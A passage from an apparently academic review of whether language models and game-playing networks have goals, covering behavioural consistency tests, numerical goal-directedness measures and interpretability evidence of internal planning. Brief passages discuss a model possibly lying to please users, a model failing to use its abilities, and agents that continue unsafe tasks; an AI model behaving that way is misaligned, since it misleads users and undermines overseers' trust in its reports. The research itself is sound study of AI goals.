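They first suggest that each session with a model might be a separate agent. An agent playing chess in one session wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while an agent in another session wants to write a good poem. This fits how people use chatbots, and it makes the evidence within a session more important. That evidence is mixed, since GPT-4 became less truthful after a long run of untruthful answers. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with agreement between sessions. Mazeika and colleagues sampled their models' answers independently, yet the answers formed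 a single ranking, so the supposed agents must have a lot in common.

The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute. If every change of wording creates a new agent with new desires, no inconsistency could count against a model, just as none counts against a shopper who may want different fruit each day. To avoid this, we would have to specify the agent and its goal at the start of a session and test whether the agent keeps pursuing that goal after interruptions and failed attempts.

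Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads it to say different things to different people. Contradictory answers may then show that the model is lying, not that it lacks beliefs. This would explain why urging a model to try harder works better than offering it a prize it supposedly wants. But if a model aims only to please, its answers should not change when "agree" moves from first to last in a list, since the user gains nothing from the change. Refusing to give advice about an entity that the model ranks low does not please the user either. Pleasing the user may be one of several influences on a model, but it does not explain all the variation in its answers.

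### Shallow dispositions, prompts and memory

Raphaël Millière argued in 2025 that current alignment training, which rewards replies that people prefer, produces only shallow dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise his view as being that models acquire prompt-dependent tendencies and do not deliberate about what they ought to do. Millière points to prompts that exploit conflicts between trained norms, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A person with a settled view of how these norms fit together would be harder to push from one to the other.

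In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, several models became more coherent when they could reason before answering, which counts somewhat against this claim. But reasoning helped least where coherence was weakest. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56 to 90 per cent for life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent for religion. Reasoning seems to help models apply values that are already fairly clear much more than it helps them settle conflicts between those values.

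A prompt does not fully determine what an agent pursues, even though users supply the goals of current agents. When Yamin and colleagues told models which medical costs to use, the costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and a minority moved the wrong way. The models' earlier tendencies evidently still affected their decisions.

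The lack of memory between sessions, which Goldstein and Levinstein count against current agents, no longer affects many systems. ChatGPT can carry information between conversations, and coding agents can save notes for later sessions. These notes let an agent resume a plan the next day, which removes one obstacle to lasting goals. They also make a new test possible, in which an experimenter could let an agent record a plan, then start a new session where the planned method no longer works. An agent that only follows its notes will keep trying that method, while one that has kept the goal should look for another.

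### How consistent people are

People also contradict themselves. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that was expected to kill 600. Offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same options in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent chose it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes a similar change of framing in its tests of language models.

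Models share some of these weaknesses. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models were, on average, more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. People show an effect in the same direction, and they may have good reason to spend more on a treat. It is harder to justify changing an answer when only the order of the options is reversed, although people sometimes do this in surveys too.

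People give inconsistent answers and still have goals, so inconsistent answers alone cannot show that a system has none. A man may contradict himself about hypothetical diseases and still spend five years training as a doctor, retaking the exams he fails and borrowing money when his savings run out. His persistence is much better evidence of what he wants than his answers to a questionnaire, but the studies of language models use questionnaires far more often than long projects.

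## Numerical measures of goal-directedness

A trainee doctor who retakes every exam she fails is more goal-directed than one who gives up after the first failure. A yes-or-no test doesn't measure this difference, so researchers have proposed ways to calculate how goal-directed a system is. They disagree about whether to compare the system with a simple mechanism, a random guesser, or the same system making full use of its abilities.

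### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two explanations of what a system does. If it is a device, it follows rules that link inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". If it is an agent, it does whatever best serves some goal. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable it is that the system is an agent:

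P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

The test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanation, the triangle wants one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. In the device explanation, each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. About 10¹⁴ sets of fixed rules fit that description. Neither explanation specifies the exact goal or rules, so the observer averages over the possibilities.

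In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. Its moves had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent explanation and about 1 in 77 million under the device explanation. The first is roughly 940 times the second, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9 per cent. The table gives the natural logarithms of such probabilities for six runs. The better explanation has the number closer to zero.

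| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | −18.0 | −37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | −83.5 | −72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | −20.1 | −45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | −64.5 | −30.3 |
| Moved at random | −141.6 | −144.1 |

An agent does not have to be efficient or keep the same goal. The slow route to the blue balloon supports the agent explanation more strongly than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. The fifth run looks like an agent's only if the observer allows for changes of goal. Otherwise the agent explanation scores −92.1, which is lower than the alternative. Each supposed change of goal makes the agent explanation less probable, so an observer cannot justify it by supposing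 a new goal at every step.

The method only compares the explanations it is given. It gave the random triangle a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither explanation fitted well. It would also give too low a probability of agency to a triangle that kept returning to an empty corner, because the corner is not on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. An agent in their sense need not look ahead, since they say that the network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo invites the intentional stance even without search. Their reason is that "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than a list of its weights.

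### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Their example of a non-agent is a stone that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. An observer who considered only what the stone actually does might conclude that it wants to stop the water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not behave differently if the pipe were wider.

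Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side of it. It slides in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, three times in four. Going left now gives it the 0.7 chance. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should switch to going left, while one that goes right out of habit will not.

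Another experiment distinguishes ends from means. The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. This test complements the counterfactual definition of intention, which does not distinguish the two.

Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. For the same reason, they say that a game program whose training has ended is generally not an agent, though its training process is. Butlin, by contrast, counts such programs as agents because of how they learned. Language models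 are harder to exclude, because a user can tell them that an action's effect has changed, and they may adapt without further training.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but only if every agent knows about each change and responds optimally. Real systems often don't meet these conditions. For example, a mouse that keeps sliding away from the cheese may want it but not have understood the ice. The procedure also gives only a yes or no, so it cannot show that one mouse is more goal-directed than another.

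### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for how goal-directed a system is. A system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it is pursuing that thing helps to predict its behaviour. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it or away from it. Getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1.

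To use this idea, one first has to decide what to expect from a mouse that wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes. A mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time might always succeed on the left and succeed 60 per cent of the time on the right. Nothing about wanting cheese implies such a difference, so the method assumes the most random behaviour that achieves the same average utility. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, which for actions d with probabilities p(d) is

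−Σ p(d) log p(d)

We want the probabilities that make this as large as possible, while they add up to 1 and give an average utility of u. Using Lagrange multipliers λ and β for these two conditions, we set the derivative for each action to zero:

−log p(d) − 1 + λ + βU(d) = 0

Solving for p(d) gives

p(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β shows how reliably the system chooses the better action. If β is zero, it guesses, and if β is very large, it almost never makes a mistake. In the mouse's case, the probability of moving towards the cheese is

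exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

which equals 0.8 when β = log 2.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better these predictions are than guessing. For a single choice among n actions, it is

MEG = max over β of E[log p(d) − log(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the system really does. For the mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction is also 0.8, and its expected log-probability is

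0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing gives an expected log-probability of log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A prediction of 0.9 would have given −0.54 instead of −0.50, because it is too high. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its expected log-probability is 0 and it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The score can also be read as evidence. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, the evidence totals 20 × 0.19, which makes its behaviour about 47 times as probable if it is pursuing cheese this reliably as if it is guessing. But a high MEG score cannot rule out habit, because it compares the goal only with guessing. A mouse with a reflex that turns it towards the smell of cheese would score 0.69 too. Orseau and colleagues would instead compare the goal with the reflex.

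MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the measure. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number or adding a constant doesn't change the score, which is sensible because utilities have no natural unit. A system scores 0 if it acts completely at random, and it scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. The highest possible score is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options in each decision. A system reaches this score if every decision has a single best action and the system always takes it. Ten decisions with four options each allow a score of up to 13.9, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

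Another result is that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its goal-directedness score must be at least as high for tomorrow's events as for next week's. An observer can therefore look for evidence of longer-term goals without waiting a week, but a high score for an event may only show that the system is using it as a means to something else.

The measure gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese a score of 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always runs towards it. This happens because β can be negative and the two mice are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by saying that the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They add that the score could be made negative whenever a system does worse than chance, which would give the fleeing mouse −0.69. Anyone who wants to know what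 a system is trying to achieve should make this change, because otherwise a program that protects its users and one that reliably harms them could receive the same score for the goal of protecting them.

When the goal of a program is unknown, a computer can search many utility functions for the one that best predicts the program's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a program has to reach a goal beyond a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they replaced more of the program's moves with random ones, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the program's score for that goal fell, because more kinds of behaviour would succeed. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest goal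 squares, and the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better.

The choice of outcomes matters even more for language models. MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text, because any behaviour fits some utility function. An investigator has to look at the text's effects, such as what a user then buys or believes. The investigator also needs to be able to try different behaviours and see what follows, which is easy in a small grid but much harder in a conversation.

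### Whether a model uses its abilities

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, do not separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual return − random return) / (return with capabilities fully used − random return)

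where the return is the average result on the task. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices produce a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that used its abilities fully would reach 18 cm. If it actually reaches 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A clumsier model that could manage only 16.5 cm at best, and does manage it, scores 1, although its tower is shorter.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. In another, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it builds these towers move by move, while the software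 sometimes replaces a move with a random one or inserts a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task combines all of these, and the model starts without knowing the heights.

To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked it only to find a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. The average return over 10,000 simulations was their estimate of what the model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. For the equal towers, they tested how many arrangements the model could generate, how accurately it calculated their heights and how well it picked the best one.

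The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask with each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

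The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar, with a few exceptions, when the researchers tested whether each model would rebuild a half-built tower of 15 blocks after they knocked it down. This consistency suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only about the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt said that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its estimated ability.

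A model can have goals and still score low. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and a model that weighs speed against accuracy might reasonably stop after one measurement. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model pursuing a different goal would also score low. A score of 1 does not rule out role play, since a model imitating a diligent builder would also measure the blocks carefully.

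Newer models have replaced all eight, so the ranking is of little use for judging current systems, but the gap between performance on parts of a task and on the whole remains. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language agents, reports that agents which make most of their individual tool calls correctly still often fail the whole task. One possible explanation in the review is that agents rarely notice and undo early mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of completing twenty steps without an error. Accumulated errors could therefore explain failures that might otherwise be put down to models not trying hard enough. However, they do not explain why Everitt and colleagues' models took fewer measurements, and that study's simulations already include the errors from each part.

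*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a language agent's moves in a grid with the best possible ones and also examined its internal states. *Just Do It!?* (2025) looks for "blind" goal-directedness, in which agents that operate a computer continue a task even when it is unsafe or makes no sense. A language model reads each agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent had such intentions. The researchers chose the version of this procedure that agreed most with human judges, so the figures measure how often observers would see an intention and are not independent evidence that there is one.

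### Scoring intent as a court might

Courts cannot observe a defendant's intent directly, so they infer it from the defendant's actions and circumstances. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) applies this approach to AI. Drawing on American case law and philosophers such as Bratman, it proposes a Functional Intentionality Test, in which evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions.

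| Dimension | Behaviour that earns a 1 | Behaviour that earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Can restate its goal but is easily redirected | Keeps its goal despite distractions |
| Foresight | Predicts only trivial consequences | Anticipates delayed or indirect consequences |
| Volition | Fills small gaps in its instructions | Starts plans of several steps by itself |
| Temporal commitment | Persists for two or three steps | Keeps to a long plan despite mild disturbance |
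| Coherence | Is partly coherent | Stays coherent through complex tasks |

The average of the five scores places a system at one of five levels. An average of 3 puts it at level 3, and an average of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses without being asked and keeps to its aims from one draft to the next. They score this program at about 3.0 and suggest that the lawyer should have to approve important clauses. They have not yet applied the test to a real system or checked whether different evaluators give the same scores.

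An equal-weight average can hide a serious gap. A system with no foresight and full marks for everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, although it could not intend the consequences of its actions. The separate scores would show this, so they are more informative than the level. Some dimensions also measure ability more than aims. A system could predict the results of its actions very well without aiming for any of them. Everitt and colleagues try to avoid confusing ability with aims.

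The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, organise their survey of agent evaluations around a different set of five, only one of which is goal-directed behaviour. The legal AI company Norm Ai uses another set, including autonomy, persistence and signs of assent. In its *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*, experts' average scores for Anthropic's models rise from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku (released March 2024) to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026). The increase may reflect greater ability as much as stronger goals.

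Legal intent may be the wrong guide to what a system is like. *The Phantom Agent*, an article on AI and legal responsibility, argues that courts use intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and that it has never simply described a state of mind. Courts sometimes treat intent as present, according to the article, even when everyone knows it is a fiction. Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)* presents its test as a way to hold designers and companies responsible, and rejects legal personhood for AI. A high score on the test could therefore justify closer supervision of a system without showing that it has intentions.

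### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such number measures a property of the system itself. In one of their examples, a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every route is equally good, so its search looks no different from aimless wandering. MEG gives a score of 0 here, as it does for any goal that a system cannot affect. They acknowledge this but point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse in the maze is equally goal-directed towards cheese.

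This is less damaging if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. Watching a mouse in a maze without cheese cannot show whether it wants cheese, just as watching a woman in a café that serves only coffee cannot show whether she prefers tea. The remedy is to put cheese in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt's measure might cope better with such cases because it allows for what an agent is able to do. But if the mouse could do no better than random movement even by using its abilities fully, the formula divides zero by zero. The Functional Intentionality Test might do better, because a mouse that systematically checked every corner would score points for persistence whether or not it found anything.

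The problem of grain is harder. Even if the mouse reliably goes to the cheese, it may want this piece or any piece, to eat now or keep for later, or just something yellow. Any goal that fits the behaviour has a slightly more specific version that fits it too. Experiments can separate many of these goals. If the mouse ignores a yellow sponge and goes to white cheese, it is not just after yellow things. The grid with the cliff shows that a measure can also favour one description over another, though in that case it favoured a narrower goal than the designers had set. No series of experiments will exclude every alternative, but this is equally true of people, and an observer usually needs to distinguish only the goals that would lead to different behaviour in the situations she cares about.

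The block-building scores also depend on how finely the goal is specified. A model that measures each block only once scores badly if its goal is to build the tallest possible tower, but very well if its goal is to build a reasonably tall tower quickly. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying the goal themselves, so their result applies only to that goal and doesn't show what other goals the model might have had.

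Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does, so the best move for each depends on the other's strategy. MEG treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed probabilities, which doesn't work if the two strategies depend on each other. Game theory offers methods for this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Holding the second mouse's strategy fixed and treating it as part of the first one's environment makes the calculation possible, but the score applies only to that opponent. As KataGo's defeats showed, a program can do very well against one opponent and badly against another. Kenton and colleagues allow for several agents that adapt to one another, though their test assumes that each responds perfectly.

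Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking for goals inside a system does not avoid these difficulties. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a measure that draws on a network's internals, and Rajcic and Søgaard reply that different systems may encode the same goal in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, and then trained a second program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because networks that only sort points do not act on anything. The experiment also examined weights, whereas most research of this kind examines activations.

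Rajcic and Søgaard conclude on these grounds that goal-directedness is not objective. MacDermott and colleagues could largely agree, since their measure starts from the intentional stance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) even counts the role of interpretation in the measure's favour, because the investigator has to state which candidate goals she is considering, so others can see and challenge the interpretation.

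Abel and colleagues hold that all agency is relative to a frame of reference, which includes where one draws the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. Some reinforcement learning programs, for example, combine a critic, which tries to make its ratings of actions match the reward, with an actor, which chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues point out that neither part seems to be trying to gain reward when analyzed alone, but the two together clearly are.

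A measurement can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary, because everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. A passenger walking along a train, for example, has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Physicists can convert one speed into the other, but nobody has a rule for converting a goal-directedness score between frames. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest preferring one that predicts or explains more.

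Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather observe how systems behave in realistic simulations. A simulation would show whether an agent harms people or returns to a task after an interruption, without anyone first naming its goal. But an observer would still need to say what the agent was pursuing, and what it would have done otherwise, to conclude that it was pursuing something.

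## Evidence from inside the network: goals, plans and look-ahead

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, change some of them and run the network again on the same input, which they cannot do with the brain of a mouse or a person. If an intention is an internal state that causes behaviour, as representationalists think, this is the most direct way to look for one. It can also help distinguish a chess program that looks ahead from one that recognises familiar patterns, even when both play the same moves.

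### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually read a network's activations by training a probe. They run the network on many inputs, record its activations and label each recording with the fact of interest, such as whether a sentence is true. The probe learns to predict the label from the activations alone. If it also succeeds on new recordings, the activations contain information about that fact.

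However, the network may not use this information. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem by studying Othello-GPT, a small network built like a language model. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line between two of their own. Othello-GPT learned from 20 million games in which a computer had picked legal moves at random. The researchers gave it only the list of moves in each game, without the board or the rules, and trained it only to predict a legal next move. Its training did not reward winning.

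After training, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Li and colleagues then trained another copy, leaving out all the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network was not just recalling games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always predicting "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Probes trained on a network with random weights were wrong about 26 per cent of the time, because even random processing preserves some information about the moves. That network could not play Othello, so a probe can evidently find information that a network does not use. The best probe on the trained network was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

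To find out whether Othello-GPT used its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed the record. Suppose there is a white disc on E6. They adjusted the activations x until the probe read the disc as black, by repeating the step

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the size of the step. They had to do this at several layers in a row, because later layers otherwise drew on unaltered activations and partly restored the original board. Finally, they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the change, the predictions contained about 2.7 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. With it, they contained about 0.1. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have met them in training. Othello-GPT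 was choosing moves according to its internal board.

A probe can also fail because the researchers looked for the wrong thing. Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which could only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that such a probe works well if it is trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. The network predicts moves for both sides, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful than the colours. The main finding also holds in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needed no labelled examples.

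Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is more like a belief than an intention. It represents the current position, and the network is no more likely to choose strong moves than weak ones. Researchers have had to study networks trained to win in order to find anything like a plan.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network of Leela Chess Zero, which plays well even without its search program, does some of the searching internally. They selected 22,500 of 900,000 chess puzzles that the network could solve but a smaller version could not, because these were the least likely to be solvable by simple rules of thumb.

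In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test whether h4 matters before the knight has moved. They first looked for a small change to the position that affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller network's. Then, in a step called activation patching, they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. If the probability of the right move falls, the activations for that square contained information the network uses to choose that move.

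Patching the square where the player's next move but one would land had an unusually large effect. Jenner and colleagues measured it in log odds, which for a move with probability p are

log(p / (1 − p))

On average, the log odds of the right move fell by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Even the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

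Some of this information travels through attention heads, the network components that move information between squares. One head often carried information from the later square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the paths of particular pieces, such as knights, and seem to compute what a piece could do after it had moved. A simple probe could also predict the player's move after next from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

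Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead over only three moves, two by the player and one reply, and chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the work on the same network and reports look-ahead of up to seven moves in some positions, as well as signs that the network represents more than one possible line of play.

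A network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead when it chooses a move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reached this conclusion by repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the network's middle layers favour the right move but its final layers choose another. A human player might similarly see a winning sacrifice but make a safe move out of habit. Researchers who find look-ahead in a network therefore still have to check whether it produced the move they want to explain.

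When it does, the network uses the later move to choose the present one, since disrupting its representation of the later move makes the present choice worse. But like Ruoss and colleagues' network, the version that Jenner and colleagues studied takes only the current position as input, so it has to work out the rook move again after the pawn takes the knight.

The best evidence of lasting plans in a game program comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with a memory to play it by model-free reinforcement learning. The network solved more levels when given extra time to process them before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

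Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plan in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For each square, one probe read the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another read the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions can trace the player's route and the path of each box many moves ahead. When the researchers altered the activations to draw a different route, the program usually followed it. They also saw the network form plans by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares until they met, much as some search programs do.

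In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues similarly used probes to predict the network's later actions. They could also change those actions by using the probes to alter its memory. In difficult positions the network sometimes paced back and forth, which lowered its score but gave it more time to process the level.

Model-free training therefore seems to have produced the kind of search that Butlin requires for action for reasons, although nobody designed the network to search. The Sokoban network also comes closer than the chess network to having an intention in Bratman's sense, because its memory can carry a plan from one move to the next. The probes show where the network is going to push the boxes but not why. To investigate why, an experimenter could move a marked square halfway through a level and see whether the arrows change to lead to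 its new position.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used poetry to test whether a language model plans ahead, even though it writes one token at a time. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have chosen each word to follow the last and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led up to it.

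The researchers built a simplified copy of the model in which fewer parts, called features, are active at once and each tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also added "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although this did not rhyme.

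Changing the feature also changed the earlier words in the line, which is good evidence of planning. If only the last word had changed, the model could have been storing a rhyme until it needed one. But the model wrote the earlier words to fit the ending, much as a person chooses means to an end. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links this kind of hidden planning to model size.

The same feature can be a prediction when the model reads someone else's poem and work like a plan when it writes its own. Human poets often choose a rhyme first, so a model trained to predict their lines would predict better if it worked out which word they were heading for. This may well be how the ability arises. But when the model writes a poem, its prediction of the last word helps cause it to write that word.

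### A language agent in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied a language agent on a task that took many steps. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a map made of text symbols and asked it to reach a goal square by the shortest route, one move at a time. The maps ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and others full of walls.

The agent's behaviour mostly fitted the goal. It did worse on larger and more crowded maps, but reflecting or rotating a map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having.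 Its training evidently still influenced its behaviour alongside the goal in the prompt.

A probe could read a rough map from the model's activations before the model began its written reasoning. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest maps. It was much worse at finding walls. After the written reasoning, the map was harder to read from the activations but the next move was easier to read, as if the model no longer used the map once it had chosen where to go.

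Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the agent's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 58 per cent on average would have been right on the map that a probe read from the agent's activations. They conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs about the maze rather than the lack of a goal. This is a sensible way to separate beliefs from goals, but the result is weaker than it looks. In an open area, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so an inaccurate map will sometimes approve a wrong move by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the real map (87 per cent) better than the probe's map (82.5 per cent), whereas we would expect the opposite if the probe had captured everything the agent was acting on.

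The researchers also trained a probe to read the agent's plan. It predicted up to ten moves at once, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. After the model's reasoning, it got the first move right 66 per cent of the time. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes often go several squares in the same direction, so a probe that detected only the first move and repeated it would also do better than chance.

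The most important check was to alter the activations, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT. Arghal and colleagues made second versions of the maps with the agent or the goal moved, and copied activations from one version to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together always changed it, whether at the symbols of the map or just before the answer. However, copying them all at the symbols is almost the same as showing the model the other map. So the study found information about the goal and the route inside the model, but not a particular state that makes the agent head for the goal. The relevant information may be spread over many layers.

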